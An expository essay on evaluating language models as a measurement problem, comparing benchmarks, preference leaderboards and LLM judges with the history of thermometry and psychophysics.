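# Measuring language-model quality: from subjective judgement to reproducible laws

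## What is being measured when a language model is evaluated

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text and writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Evaluating a model means finding out how good it is, for example whether it gets sums right, writes working software, refuses dangerous requests or helps the person using it. Test results already inform decisions in areas including companies' release criteria, marketing, procurement guidelines and public policy, according to *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

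Most evaluations produce a number, which people treat like a weight or a temperature. They subtract one model's score from another's, average scores across tests and plot the averages over time. These operations make sense for weights because a good balance gives the same reading twice, an extra kilogram means the same anywhere on the scale, weight enters into physical laws, and the reading doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It is less clear how far this is true of scores for claims like "this model reasons well" or "this assistant is helpful", and the answer depends a good deal on how the grading was done.

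### Ways of grading a model

The simplest way to evaluate a language model is to try it and form an opinion, which users call "vibe-testing". In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media. Nearly all were AI specialists or other technical people, so the results are weak evidence about the general public. Of these volunteers, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had met a model that "felt" significantly different from what its test scores suggested. People mostly try tasks from their own work and compare two answers. Some keep a favourite prompt. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) asks models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and calls this his "deeply unscientific benchmark". When people began to wonder whether AI companies were training their models for the pelican, Dylan Castillo turned the informal trial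 into something close to a benchmark. He combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts, and ran each prompt three times through seven models.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and each question or task in it is an item. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school math word problems. The model gives a short answer, and a program checks whether it exactly matches the answer key. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use GSM8K to separate three things that are easily confused: the phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), the task (answering these word problems) and the metric (exact match). They reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score. This kind of scoring requires no human judgement while the program runs, but people used their judgement earlier to pick the items and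 write the answer key.

In a preference vote, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Arena, a public website, collects such votes from visitors who do not know which model wrote which answer, and turns them into ratings with the Elo method used in chess. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings by the Chinese news site IT之家, listed three versions of Google's Gemini 4 at the top for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, with 1527, 1520 and 1513 points. Under the usual Elo formula, a model that leads another by *d* points should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes between them. With a lead of 14 points, the first-place model should therefore win about 52 of every 100 votes against the third. IT之家 warns that the ratings reflect users' subjective preferences and are not an absolute test of ability.

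Experts can also do the comparing, but it is slow. One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview* describes a test in which OpenAI collected realistic work projects that take a human expert four to seven hours on average. Models and paid professionals both did the projects, and a separate group of experts graded the results without knowing which came from a machine. The grading took over an hour per question.

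Costs like that are one reason to have another model do the grading. Such a model is called an LLM judge (LLM is short for large language model). Bean and colleagues found LLM judges in 17.1% of their benchmarks and human ratings in 13.0%. The judge receives the answers and some instructions, often a rubric (a written list of criteria), and returns a grade or a choice. The instructions can decide the outcome. Itzhak and colleagues had judge models compare answers to programming problems on behalf of different imagined users. In comparisons between OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and its smaller GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models won 3% of the time when the judge stood in for a beginner and 91% when it stood in for an advanced user, with the problems unchanged. Rewriting the problems to suit the beginner raised the 3% to 77%.

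### The table underneath

Whatever the grading method, the raw result is a table. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, calls it the response matrix. It has one row for each model and one column for each item, and each cell records how that model did on that item. In the invented example below, 1 means a right answer and 0 means a wrong one.

| | Sum | Word problem | Software fault | Legal question | Total |
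|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Models B and C tie on the total, although they have no success in common. Model A solved everything B solved, plus the software fault, so no weighting of the items can put B ahead of A. The order of A and C, however, depends on the weights. If the legal question counts three times, as it might for a law firm, C moves ahead of A by 4 to 3, even though the results are the same. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, counts this among the main obstacles to measuring AI, because when one system excels at some tasks and lags at others, there may be no single ranking from worse to better.

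Real tables are larger and messier. The one for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, has 134 rows and 500 columns. The one for LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding programming problems, has 72 rows and 1,055 columns but is only 88.8% full, because older models were never tested on the newer problems. In tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, a row stands for a model plus its scaffold, the surrounding software that lets the model search, use tools and recover from errors. A 1 in such a row is therefore partly due to the scaffold. Cells can also hold fractions or a judge's grades instead of zeros and ones. Preference votes fit the format less well, because each vote compares two rows.

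Test items usually matter only as evidence about a construct, the quality that a test is meant to measure but that nobody observes directly, such as reasoning or helpfulness. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements, or different raters on one panel, agree. Validity is whether a score measures the construct it is said to measure. A judge model that always picked the first answer would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because its choices would not depend on the quality of the answers. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a benchmark result is an inference about capability, though it looks like a direct measurement, and that the inference presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable at a task.

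### What a score allows one to say

Even if the inference is sound and the score tracks the construct, the score may support only weak statements about it. The standard vocabulary for describing these limits comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who wrote after a British committee had spent seven years failing to agree on whether human sensation can be measured. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) defined measurement broadly as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and classified scales by how the numbers can be changed without losing information.

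| Scale | Example | Change that loses nothing | Claim the scale supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football players | Exchange any numbers for others, one for one | "different" |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | "better" |
| Interval | Temperature in degrees Celsius | Multiply by a positive constant, then add a constant | "twice the gain" |
| Ratio | Length | Multiply by a positive constant | "twice as good" |

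Temperature shows how the test works. Sixty is twice thirty, but 60 °C and 30 °C are 140 °F and 86 °F, and 140 is only about 1.6 times 86. Whether one temperature is "twice" another therefore depends on the scale, so the ratio is not a fact about heat. Ratios of temperature differences are the same on both scales. The rise from 20 °C to 40 °C is twice the rise from 10 °C to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit the rises are 36 and 18 degrees, which is also two to one. Length has a true zero, so a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

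An average can mislead on an ordinal scale. Suppose a judge grades three answers from each of two models on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). One model gets 3, 3, 3 and the other gets 1, 4, 5. The averages are 3 and 3.33, so the uneven model leads. But if only the order of the grades means anything, they could just as well be numbered 1, 4, 8, 9 and 10. The averages are then 8 and 6.67, so the steady model leads. The uneven model has the higher median, or middle grade, under both labellings. Stevens knew that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal data. He saw little point in outlawing the practice, since it often led to fruitful results, but he asked for caution about the conclusions.

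Perrier sorts AI measurements into these types. A place on a leaderboard is ordinal. An ability score from item response theory, a family of statistical models that infer ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, would be an interval measure with an arbitrary zero. Training time, energy use and parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model) are ratio measures. Arena's ratings behave much like interval measures. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change the votes the formula predicts, so it makes no sense to call a model rated 1527 some percentage better than one rated 1503. The difference between their ratings gives the odds that one will beat the other in a vote.

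The scale type of the most common score, the percentage of items correct, depends on what the score is taken to represent. As a count of right answers, it is a ratio measure, because a model with 80 right answers has twice as many as a model with 40. As a measure of mathematical ability, it may be only ordinal, because the second 40 items could be far harder than the first, or nearly the same question repeated. Statisticians have disputed Stevens's scheme since he proposed it. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use it to choose their statistics have ignored both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. The scheme is probably too rigid for choosing statistics, but it works well for checking claims such as "twice as good".

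### Three accounts of what a measurement is

If two benchmarks labelled "reasoning" rank the same two models in opposite order, how we interpret the disagreement depends on what we think measurement is. Philosophers have offered several accounts of measurement.

Operationalists hold that a quantity is whatever the procedure yields. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". Taken strictly, this makes length by ruler and length by timed light pulses two different quantities, which people may call by one name only as long as the results agree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. On this view the two benchmarks measure two things, reasoning-1 and reasoning-2, so they do not conflict. The drawback is that no benchmark can ever mismeasure its own quantity. Bridgman later gave up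 the idea that he had a comprehensive theory of meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*.

The representational theory of measurement starts from relations among the things being measured. A scale of length, for example, assigns numbers to rods so that longer rods get larger numbers and laying rods end to end corresponds to adding their lengths. *Representational Measurement Theory*, a handbook chapter, traces the theory in part to social scientists who knew enough physics and mathematics to adapt the classical models to psychology, where sensations cannot be laid end to end as rods can. For language models, one can check whether "at least as capable as" is transitive, so that if A matches or beats B, and B matches or beats C, then A matches or beats C. One can also check whether the order holds across tasks. If the two reasoning benchmarks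 keep ranking the models differently, it does not, and no single scale of reasoning represents these models.

Realists hold that a quantity exists whether or not anyone measures it, and that it causes the instrument's reading. Michell (2004), in *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, describes measurement as estimating the ratio between a magnitude and a unit, which presupposes that the attribute has magnitudes. If two reasoning benchmarks give conflicting results, a realist will say that at least one is in error or that something other than reasoning is affecting the scores. The best argument for realism is that it accounts for measurement error. Scientists try to make instruments more accurate, and accuracy means closeness to a true value. Realism also explains why different procedures so often agree, since they respond to the same quantity. Such agreement took a long time to reach for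 temperature, and researchers cannot assume it in advance for reasoning in language models.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these accounts as compatible in principle, and in practice evaluators borrow from all of them. But strict operationalism conflicts with the reasons people run evaluations. A hospital that looks up a model's score on medical exam questions wants to know how the model will perform with real patients, and it can't learn that from a quantity defined only by the exam. Perrier settles on what he calls methodological realism, in which evaluators assume that stable hidden attributes exist, build measures of them, and take consistent and predictive results as evidence that the assumption was right. That seems a reasonable working position, provided evaluators accept that the assumption may turn out to be wrong.

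### Four claims inside one ambition

Calls to turn evaluation into a science began to multiply in 2024. In January, Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) asked for rigorous procedures because AI companies' safety policies already relied on test results and legislation might come to do the same. Researchers who had worked on evaluation for longer supported the message in the *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), but raised concerns about repeating earlier work. In March, Gal's *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (2024) opened with the example of Volkswagen's cars, which cut their emissions in the laboratory but not on the road.

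Later authors described what the science would need. Weidinger and colleagues list theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent results and work in other settings, and steady refinement of both. Perrier argues that researchers should report every measurement with its scale and the transformations that preserve its meaning. Truong and Koyejo's 2026 textbook, *AI Measurement Science*, treats evaluation throughout as statistical inference of hidden properties from observed answers.

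"Making evaluation scientific" can thus mean quite different things. It helps to split the ambition into four claims, because any of them can hold while others fail:

1. Results repeat: someone who runs the evaluation again gets the same answer, within a stated margin.
2. Scales have a formal definition: it is clear whether a score supports "better", "twice the gain" or "twice as good".
3. The quantities obey laws: a formula connects them to other quantities and predicts new cases.
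4. No human judgement is needed to obtain the result.

Arena, where every vote is a person's preference, is a fair example of repeatable opinion. In early September 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at its "high" setting, at 1505 ± 4 points from 72,099 votes. In late November the same model stood at 1503. The later score probably rests largely on the same votes, so this stability is weaker evidence than an independent repetition would be.

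A program marks the answers on a benchmark like GSM8K, but the score has no defined scale beyond the number of right answers. Repeating the test may not produce the same score, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt on different occasions.

Laws can also be based on human judgement. In 1860 Gustav Fechner derived a logarithmic law of sensation from people's reports of which differences they could just notice, assuming that all such differences are equal steps. The scaling laws of language models, by contrast, involve no opinion. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. The error is usually measured on predicting text, so it is of little use to someone who wants help with a tax return.

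The demand to do without human judgement also goes further than most of the literature. Truong and Koyejo, for example, treat raters as one more source of variation, which an evaluator can estimate and then reduce by adding raters.

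## How temperature became a measurable quantity

For most of history, people could only tell how hot something was by touching it, so temperature was a matter of opinion. Getting from touch to a well-defined scale took about 250 years. The main obstacle was checking an instrument when nobody had a correct one to compare it with, a problem that will be familiar to anyone who evaluates language models. The philosopher Hasok Chang reconstructed how it was solved in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

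### From touch to workshop scales

Touch is an unreliable guide to temperature. If you keep one hand in hot water and the other in cold water for a minute, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope, a device in which a fluid visibly expands as it warms, gives a single reading for the lukewarm water, so we conclude that the sensations were wrong.

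That conclusion is odd, because people originally trusted thermoscopes because the fluid rose when things felt hotter. Chang's explanation is that a new standard must agree with the old one well enough overall, but can then overrule it in particular cases. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, calls this explanation the "principle of respect". Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, gives the example of caves, which are warmer in summer than in winter, contrary to what visitors feel. Thermoscopes were better than touch because they put things in the same order for different people and on different days, but they gave only that order. In Stevens's terms, they were ordinal instruments.

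Makers put numbers on their instruments, but the numbers meant little outside the workshop. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". To make thermometers comparable, a maker needs two fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. He marks both on each instrument and divides the distance between them into equal degrees. People proposed the first night frost, melting butter, congealing aniseed oil, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still. A thermoscope, which shows changes in temperature without a numerical scale, can rule out bad candidates, because a point is not fixed if the fluid stands higher there one day than the next.

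### The trouble with boiling water

Boiling water was a popular fixed point for thermometers, but an unreliable one. *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) describes a 1750s thermometer by George Adams, instrument-maker to George III, that has two boiling points, one at about 204 °F, where water "begins to boyle", and one at 212 °F, where it "boyles vehemently". In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee to settle the fixed points. Part of the variation came from atmospheric pressure, so the committee chose a standard pressure of 29.8 inches of mercury.

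Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan physicist on the committee, had noticed that dissolved air makes water boil at a lower temperature. To remove the air, he shook a flask of water almost continuously for four weeks. The water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled off explosively. In the 1810s Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 101.2 °C in a glass vessel and at exactly 100 °C in a metal one. To check these reports, Chang repeated the experiments in a London laboratory in 2004 and 2007. He easily found differences of 3 °C between vessels, with the lowest temperatures in metal and the highest in some ceramics.

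Variations in water's boiling point did not prevent people from making usable thermometers, partly because they were not careful about how they boiled the water. University of Cambridge's *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?* explains that water does boil close to 100 °C under ordinary conditions, when it is full of air and the pot is slightly dirty. This was steady enough for makers to calibrate thermometers on the assumption that water boils at a fixed temperature. Investigators could then use those thermometers to discover and study the conditions under which it doesn't.

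The committee's remedy was to hang the thermometer in the steam instead of dipping it in the water. According to the University of Cambridge, De Luc objected that nobody had shown steam to have a fixed temperature. His objection was fair, but the remedy worked. In 1842 François Marcet found that when water boiled at over 105 °C, its steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100 °C. The reason began to emerge around 1880, when John Aitken showed that without dust in the air, steam can cool well below its normal condensing temperature and remain steam. The steam point had looked fixed because air is nearly always dusty and nobody had thought to filter it. Chang concludes that fixed points "must be manufactured" where nature does not supply defensible ones (quoted in Granados Mateo, *How scientists made temperature measurable*).

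### Mercury, alcohol and water disagree

Suppose that makers agree on freezing and boiling water as 0 and 100 and divide the distance between them evenly. If *V* is the volume of the liquid, the thermometer's reading is then

*t* = 100 × (*V* − *V*₀) / (*V*₁₀₀ − *V*₀)

where *V*₀ and *V*₁₀₀ are the volumes at the two fixed points. Thermometers containing different liquids agree at 0 and 100 by construction. In between they do not, as the figures that NYU takes from Chang's book show. Each row is one bath with three thermometers in it.

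| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The obvious response is to find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature. Chang calls the difficulty with this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" comes from the Greek word for law). It runs as follows:

1. We want to measure a quantity *X*, here temperature.
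2. We cannot observe *X* directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, *Y*, here the volume of a liquid.
3. The inference needs a law that gives *X* as a function of *Y*, *X* = *f*(*Y*).
4. To test that law we would have to compare values of *Y* with values of *X*, but the only values of *X* we have are the ones we inferred by assuming the law.

The same circularity arises outside physics. The conference abstract *Measurement hermeneutics and standardization* points out that checking a quality-of-life questionnaire seems to require already knowing how quality of life changes as a disease progresses, which is what the questionnaire was supposed to show.

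De Luc tested thermometers by mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing point and at the boiling point, reasoning that the mixture must be exactly halfway between the two. On his scale, where water boils at 80, that is 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6 in this mixture, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, and De Luc declared that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton and René-Just Haüy each had a theory of heat on which it does not. Dalton's theory implied that De Luc's figures were too low, and Haüy's that they were too high. Deciding between them would require measuring how much heat water takes per degree at different temperatures, which itself requires a reliable thermometer.

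The accounts of measurement from the previous section treat the three liquids differently. For an operationalist, mercury-temperature, alcohol-temperature and water-temperature are three separate quantities, so there is no reason to prefer mercury or to look for anything better. The representational theory is more informative. All three liquids put the five baths in the same order, which justifies calling one bath hotter than another. (Very close to freezing, water fails even at this, because it shrinks as it warms from 0 °C to about 4 °C.) But from the second bath to the third and from the third to the fourth, mercury rises by 25 degrees each time, while alcohol rises by 22 and then 26, and water by 21 and then 31. Whether the two steps are equal depends on the liquid, so the readings did not yet justify an interval scale.

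A realist would say that at most one liquid gives correct temperature readings. I think this view was the most influential historically because it gave people a reason to keep looking, but it isn't enough to determine which liquid to choose.

### Regnault lowers the bar

Henri Victor Regnault, who was measuring the properties of steam for the French government, made progress in the 1840s by testing whether thermometers of one type agree with each other when the maker changes details that ought not to matter. He called this property comparability, and he did not try to show that any thermometer was true. The test assumes only that a body has one temperature at a time. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath show different temperatures, at least one must be wrong, even if we don't know the correct temperature.

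Mercury failed as a standard because thermometers made of different glass disagreed at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354.0 °C, although both had agreed at 100 °C. Air thermometers were much more consistent. Regnault compared two, one containing air about a quarter less dense than the other, and they never differed by more than 0.3 °C up to about 340 °C. Some other gases were less suitable. A thermometer containing sulphur dioxide, then called sulphurous acid, differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 °C by 320 °C.

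Passing this test doesn't make a thermometer correct, because all instruments of a type could share the same error. The test might also have failed to single out one type, because two types could have passed while disagreeing with each other, or none could have passed. Regnault himself still used mercury thermometers, which he had discredited, to measure the temperature of the air in his apparatus's thin connecting tubes. That was defensible, because the tubes held little air, mercury is reliable at moderate temperatures, and the test concerned the final readings.

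### Thomson's definition and the gases that nearly fit it

Regnault's results left temperature tied to a particular substance. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, granted in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* that the air thermometer was good enough for practical work, but called its scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He wanted a definition that did not depend on any substance, and he found one in Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine gets out of each unit of heat depends only on the temperatures of its hot and cold ends, not on whether it runs on steam or air. Thomson therefore proposed to call two degrees equal if a unit of heat falling through either one yields the same work. On this scale, 200 °C by the air thermometer came out at about 180.

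He soon had to give it up. Carnot's theory treated heat like water in a mill, with as much flowing out as in, and James Joule persuaded Thomson that an engine turns some of the heat into work. In 1854 Thomson defined temperature again, as a ratio:

*T*₁ / *T*₂ = *Q*₁ / *Q*₂

Here *Q*₁ is the heat that a perfect engine takes in at the hot end and *Q*₂ is the heat it gives up at the cold end. If it takes in 400 units and gives up 300, the two temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3. This is a ratio scale with a true zero, so "twice as hot" now has a definite meaning.

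Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson and Joule needed an indirect way to measure absolute temperature. They argued that a thermometer containing an ideal gas would read it exactly. To find out how far real gases depart from the ideal, they forced gas through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature, but a real gas generally cools a little, and one can calculate a correction from the cooling. For the air thermometer, the correction was 0.03 °C at 20 °C and 0.41 °C at 300 °C. Regnault had therefore picked a very nearly accurate instrument, even though his criterion for choosing it didn't involve accuracy.

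The method is still circular, because measuring the cooling requires a thermometer. Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier showed in the 1880s how to deal with this. The law for a real gas can be written as *pv* = (1 − φ)*RT*, where *p* is pressure, *v* is volume, *R* is a constant and φ is a small correction. One first assumes that the air thermometer gives *T*, and estimates φ from the cooling experiments. One then uses φ to correct the air thermometer, and estimates φ again from the corrected readings. This works because the errors shrink at each step. NYU gives φ for standard pressure at the melting point of ice as about 0.0012, and it varies as 1/*T*³, so an error of half a degree in *T* at that point changes φ by only about half a per cent of its value. Chang adds that one small correction is not enough, and that the corrections should get smaller for each gas and the different gases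 should converge on the same temperature.

### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls the general pattern epistemic iteration. Investigators use a standard they know to be imperfect to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. Sensation led to thermoscopes, thermoscopes helped to pick out fixed points, fixed points made thermometers possible, and thermometers supplied the data for a theory that corrected them. Some stages only add detail to the previous one, while others contradict it, much as Chang can see the scratches on his glasses while wearing them.

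NYU illustrates this with a problem that Fahrenheit ran into. He wanted the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the vessel's own temperature affected the result, and he could not set the vessel to the mixture's temperature without knowing it. Chang suggests starting the vessel at a guessed temperature, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to the measured value and repeating. As an invented example, suppose the mixture would be at 60° without the vessel's influence, and the vessel accounts for a fifth of the total heat capacity. Starting the vessel at 50° gives 58°, starting it at 58° gives 59.6°, and the next round gives 59.92°. The measurements approach 60° even though the experimenter did not know that value beforehand. Such procedures can also fail to converge, so it matters to check that the corrections shrink.

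Chang argues that we cannot judge progress in measuring temperature by closeness to the true value, because nobody has independent access to it. We can judge progress only by criteria such as precision, consistency and scope. Isaac thinks this concedes too much. He argues that when methods based on different theories produce the same number, their agreement is evidence of something stable in the world, even if our description of it later changes. His main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of substance, which physicists obtained from the jiggling of particles in a liquid and, independently, from the charge on oil drops.

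Some cases from the history of thermometry support Isaac's view. In Siberia in the 1730s or early 1740s, Johann Gmelin recorded −120 °F, but the mercury in his thermometer had frozen, so the reading was worthless. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured mercury's freezing point with a thermocouple, which works by electric current, after checking it against an air thermometer. He got −40.5 °C, and six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree, according to NYU. Gas, electric current and alcohol would be unlikely to agree so closely unless they were responding to the same thing. For high temperatures, the potter Josiah Wedgwood relied on a single method, the shrinkage of clay in a kiln. His conversion to Fahrenheit put the melting point of gold at 5,237 °F, while the modern figure is 1,948 °F. None of his critics' methods was better founded than his, but their results agreed with each other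 much more closely than with his.

### How language models compare

Chang and Barwich (2015) argue in *Sensory Measurements* that tests of people's sense of smell face the same problems as thermometers and address them through the same iterative process. The history of temperature measurement is therefore relevant beyond physics, and a comparison with language models is at least worth making, though it does not hold in every respect.

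A model with published weights (the numbers it learned in training) could serve as a fixed point because the weights never change, but its score also depends on the inference software, the programs that turn weights into answers. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared the same models on different inference software, and Llama 3.1 8B scored ten percentage points lower on GSM8K with Ollama than with the reference software. The models kept the same order in 19 of 20 combinations of software and benchmark, which the study attributes to large gaps between the models. In the tests reported in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026), Ollama loaded a separately packaged copy of the weights, so differences there combine the effects of the software and the copy. Thermometer makers faced a similar problem, since Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at a higher temperature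 in glass pots than in metal ones, and a Royal Society committee set out a standard procedure for fixing the boiling point. A similar effort has begun for language models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI now offers a tool for checking whether outside vendors run its open models correctly, which takes about 15 hours on two large servers, and in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* it promises a public leaderboard of the vendors' results.

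People could serve as reference points instead. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite Chang and propose setting the levels of a scale by the share of the world's population that would succeed at a task. If a fraction *p* would succeed, the task's level is −log_*B*(*p*). With *B* = 10, a task that one person in a hundred can do is at level 2. They prefer this to scales anchored on a population of models, which they call "very volatile". Indices that combine many benchmarks generally lack fixed anchors. The proposal's weakness is that no test has sampled the whole world, so a language model estimates the missing figures from the results of particular groups. Using a model to calibrate a scale for models doesn't in itself invalidate the scale, for the reasons Callendar and Le Chatelier gave. But Callendar and Le Chatelier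 could check that their corrections shrank, while Romero and colleagues can check the extrapolation only on groups for which they have data.

The closest equivalent to Regnault's test is to run one benchmark several times while changing details that shouldn't affect the score. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the research group Epoch AI did this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The same model scored between 74 and 80 per cent depending on the configuration. Popular testing programs differ in how they word the prompt and in how much randomness they allow in the model's choice of words, a setting engineers call "temperature". Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes that such differences make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare. Benchmarks therefore seem more like mercury thermometers,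 whose readings varied with the type of glass, than like Regnault's air thermometers, which agreed with one another.

I'm less sure that Regnault's assumption carries over to language models. A bath has one temperature, so any spread in the readings must be error. If a model reasons better with one prompt wording than another, part of the spread in its scores may be a fact about the model. Someone has to decide which details belong to the measuring instrument, like a thermometer's glass, and which belong to the model, and there is no agreed way to do this.

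The evidence on independent instruments is mixed. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be identical order. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Benchmarks therefore resemble decent thermoscopes, which agree on order most of the time, but they agree nearly as well when they test different things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that if a mathematics test correlates no better with another mathematics test than with geography trivia, it is hard to claim that the two mathematics tests measure mathematics in particular. Newer and larger models tend to be better at most things, and that alone would produce high correlations.

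Benchmarks, like Gmelin's mercury, have a limited range. The forum essay *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test whose items are all too hard cannot distinguish weak models from very weak ones, and that one that is too easy has the same problem with strong models. Pouillet addressed this by using instruments with overlapping ranges, and evaluators can do the same by giving the same models both an old test and a harder new one.

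Model quality differs from temperature in two ways for which the history of thermometry offers no remedy. First, bodies left in contact reach a common temperature, whatever they are made of, which is a large part of why one number is enough to describe temperature. Nothing comparable happens between models, whose strengths differ from task to task. Second, developers can train a model on the kind of question a benchmark contains, whereas mercury did not behave differently because people used it in thermometers.

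Perrier criticizes AI evaluation for relying on ad hoc metrics without a coherent theory. By the standard of thermometry, this is normal for a young field. Fahrenheit was making thermometers around 1720, and Thomson's second definition of absolute temperature came in 1854. But a theory needs good data. Thomson calculated his first absolute scale using Regnault's measurements of steam, which Regnault could make because he had already done the tedious work of finding thermometers that agreed with each other.

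## How loudness, colour, pungency and speech quality were measured

Loudness is how strong a sound seems to a listener, so it depends on people in a way that temperature does not. The same is true of colour, the hotness of a chilli and the quality of a telephone line, which makes all four more like the helpfulness of a language model than temperature is. All four have standard measurements today, and machines do most of the measuring. But each machine was designed using people's judgements, and the machines differ a good deal in which parts of those judgements they preserve.

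### From barely noticeable differences to a law

Psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, began with the smallest differences people can notice. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Ernst Heinrich Weber found that this difference is a constant fraction of the stimulus. His rule is Δ*I*/*I* = *c*, where *I* is the intensity of the stimulus, Δ*I* is the smallest noticeable increase, and *c* is a constant that differs for each sense. Appalachian State University's *October 22, 1850* puts *c* at about 0.04 for small lifted weights. At that value, a person can just tell 104 grams from 100, and 1,040 from 1,000. This threshold is statistical, since under a common procedure people confuse two such weights half the time.

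Weber's law is about weights, and Gustav Fechner wanted to know the amount of sensation. Fechner, in *Elements of Psychophysics*, derived it as follows, with *S* for the strength of the sensation:

1. By Weber's law, a small increase in sensation, d*S*, stays the same as long as the relative increase in the stimulus, d*I*/*I*, stays the same.
2. For very small changes, the increase in sensation is proportional to the increase in the stimulus, so doubling d*I* doubles d*S*. Fechner took this from mathematics and not from experiment.
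3. Only one equation satisfies both conditions: d*S* = *k* d*I*/*I*.
4. Adding up all the small increases (integrating) gives *S* = *k* log *I* plus a constant.
5. Sensation begins at a threshold *I*₀, the weakest stimulus a person notices. Setting *S* = 0 there fixes the constant, and the result is *S* = *k* log(*I*/*I*₀).

If each barely noticeable step is 4%, doubling a weight takes about 18 steps, whether from 100 grams to 200 or from one kilogram to two. Both doublings therefore add the same amount of heaviness on Fechner's scale. Below the threshold, the formula gives negative values, which Fechner took to represent unconscious sensations.

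Weber had shown that 4 grams added to 100 is as hard to notice as 40 grams added to 1,000. Fechner's first step, which is the weak point, was to treat the two as equally large sensations. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, identifies two assumptions in this step: that all just-noticeable differences are the same size, and that they add up as physical units do. Fechner could test neither without already having a measure of sensation, the same circular problem that thermometer makers had faced. Near the end of his life he still held, in *My own viewpoint on mental measurement*, that magnitudes judged equal may be added, so that *n* of them make a magnitude *n* times as large.

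Luchetti points out a third assumption, which got less criticism, that human bodies are alike enough for one to stand in for the rest. Fechner was the only subject in his weight-comparison experiments. He repeated the comparisons many times and described his errors with a normal distribution, which dealt with his own inconsistency but not with differences between people.

### Stevens asks for ratios

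In the 1930s S. S. Stevens, who later classified the types of scale, measured loudness more directly. He had people judge when one tone was half or twice as loud as another, instead of adding up tiny differences. From these judgements he built the sone scale, on which a tone of 2 sones should sound twice as loud as a tone of 1.

The new scale let researchers check Fechner's assumption that just-noticeable differences all feel the same size. Stevens (1957), in *On the psychophysical law*, reported that just-noticeable differences in loudness feel larger as the sound gets louder, while those in pitch feel about equal. Fechner's assumption therefore seems to work for pitch but not for loudness, brightness or heaviness.

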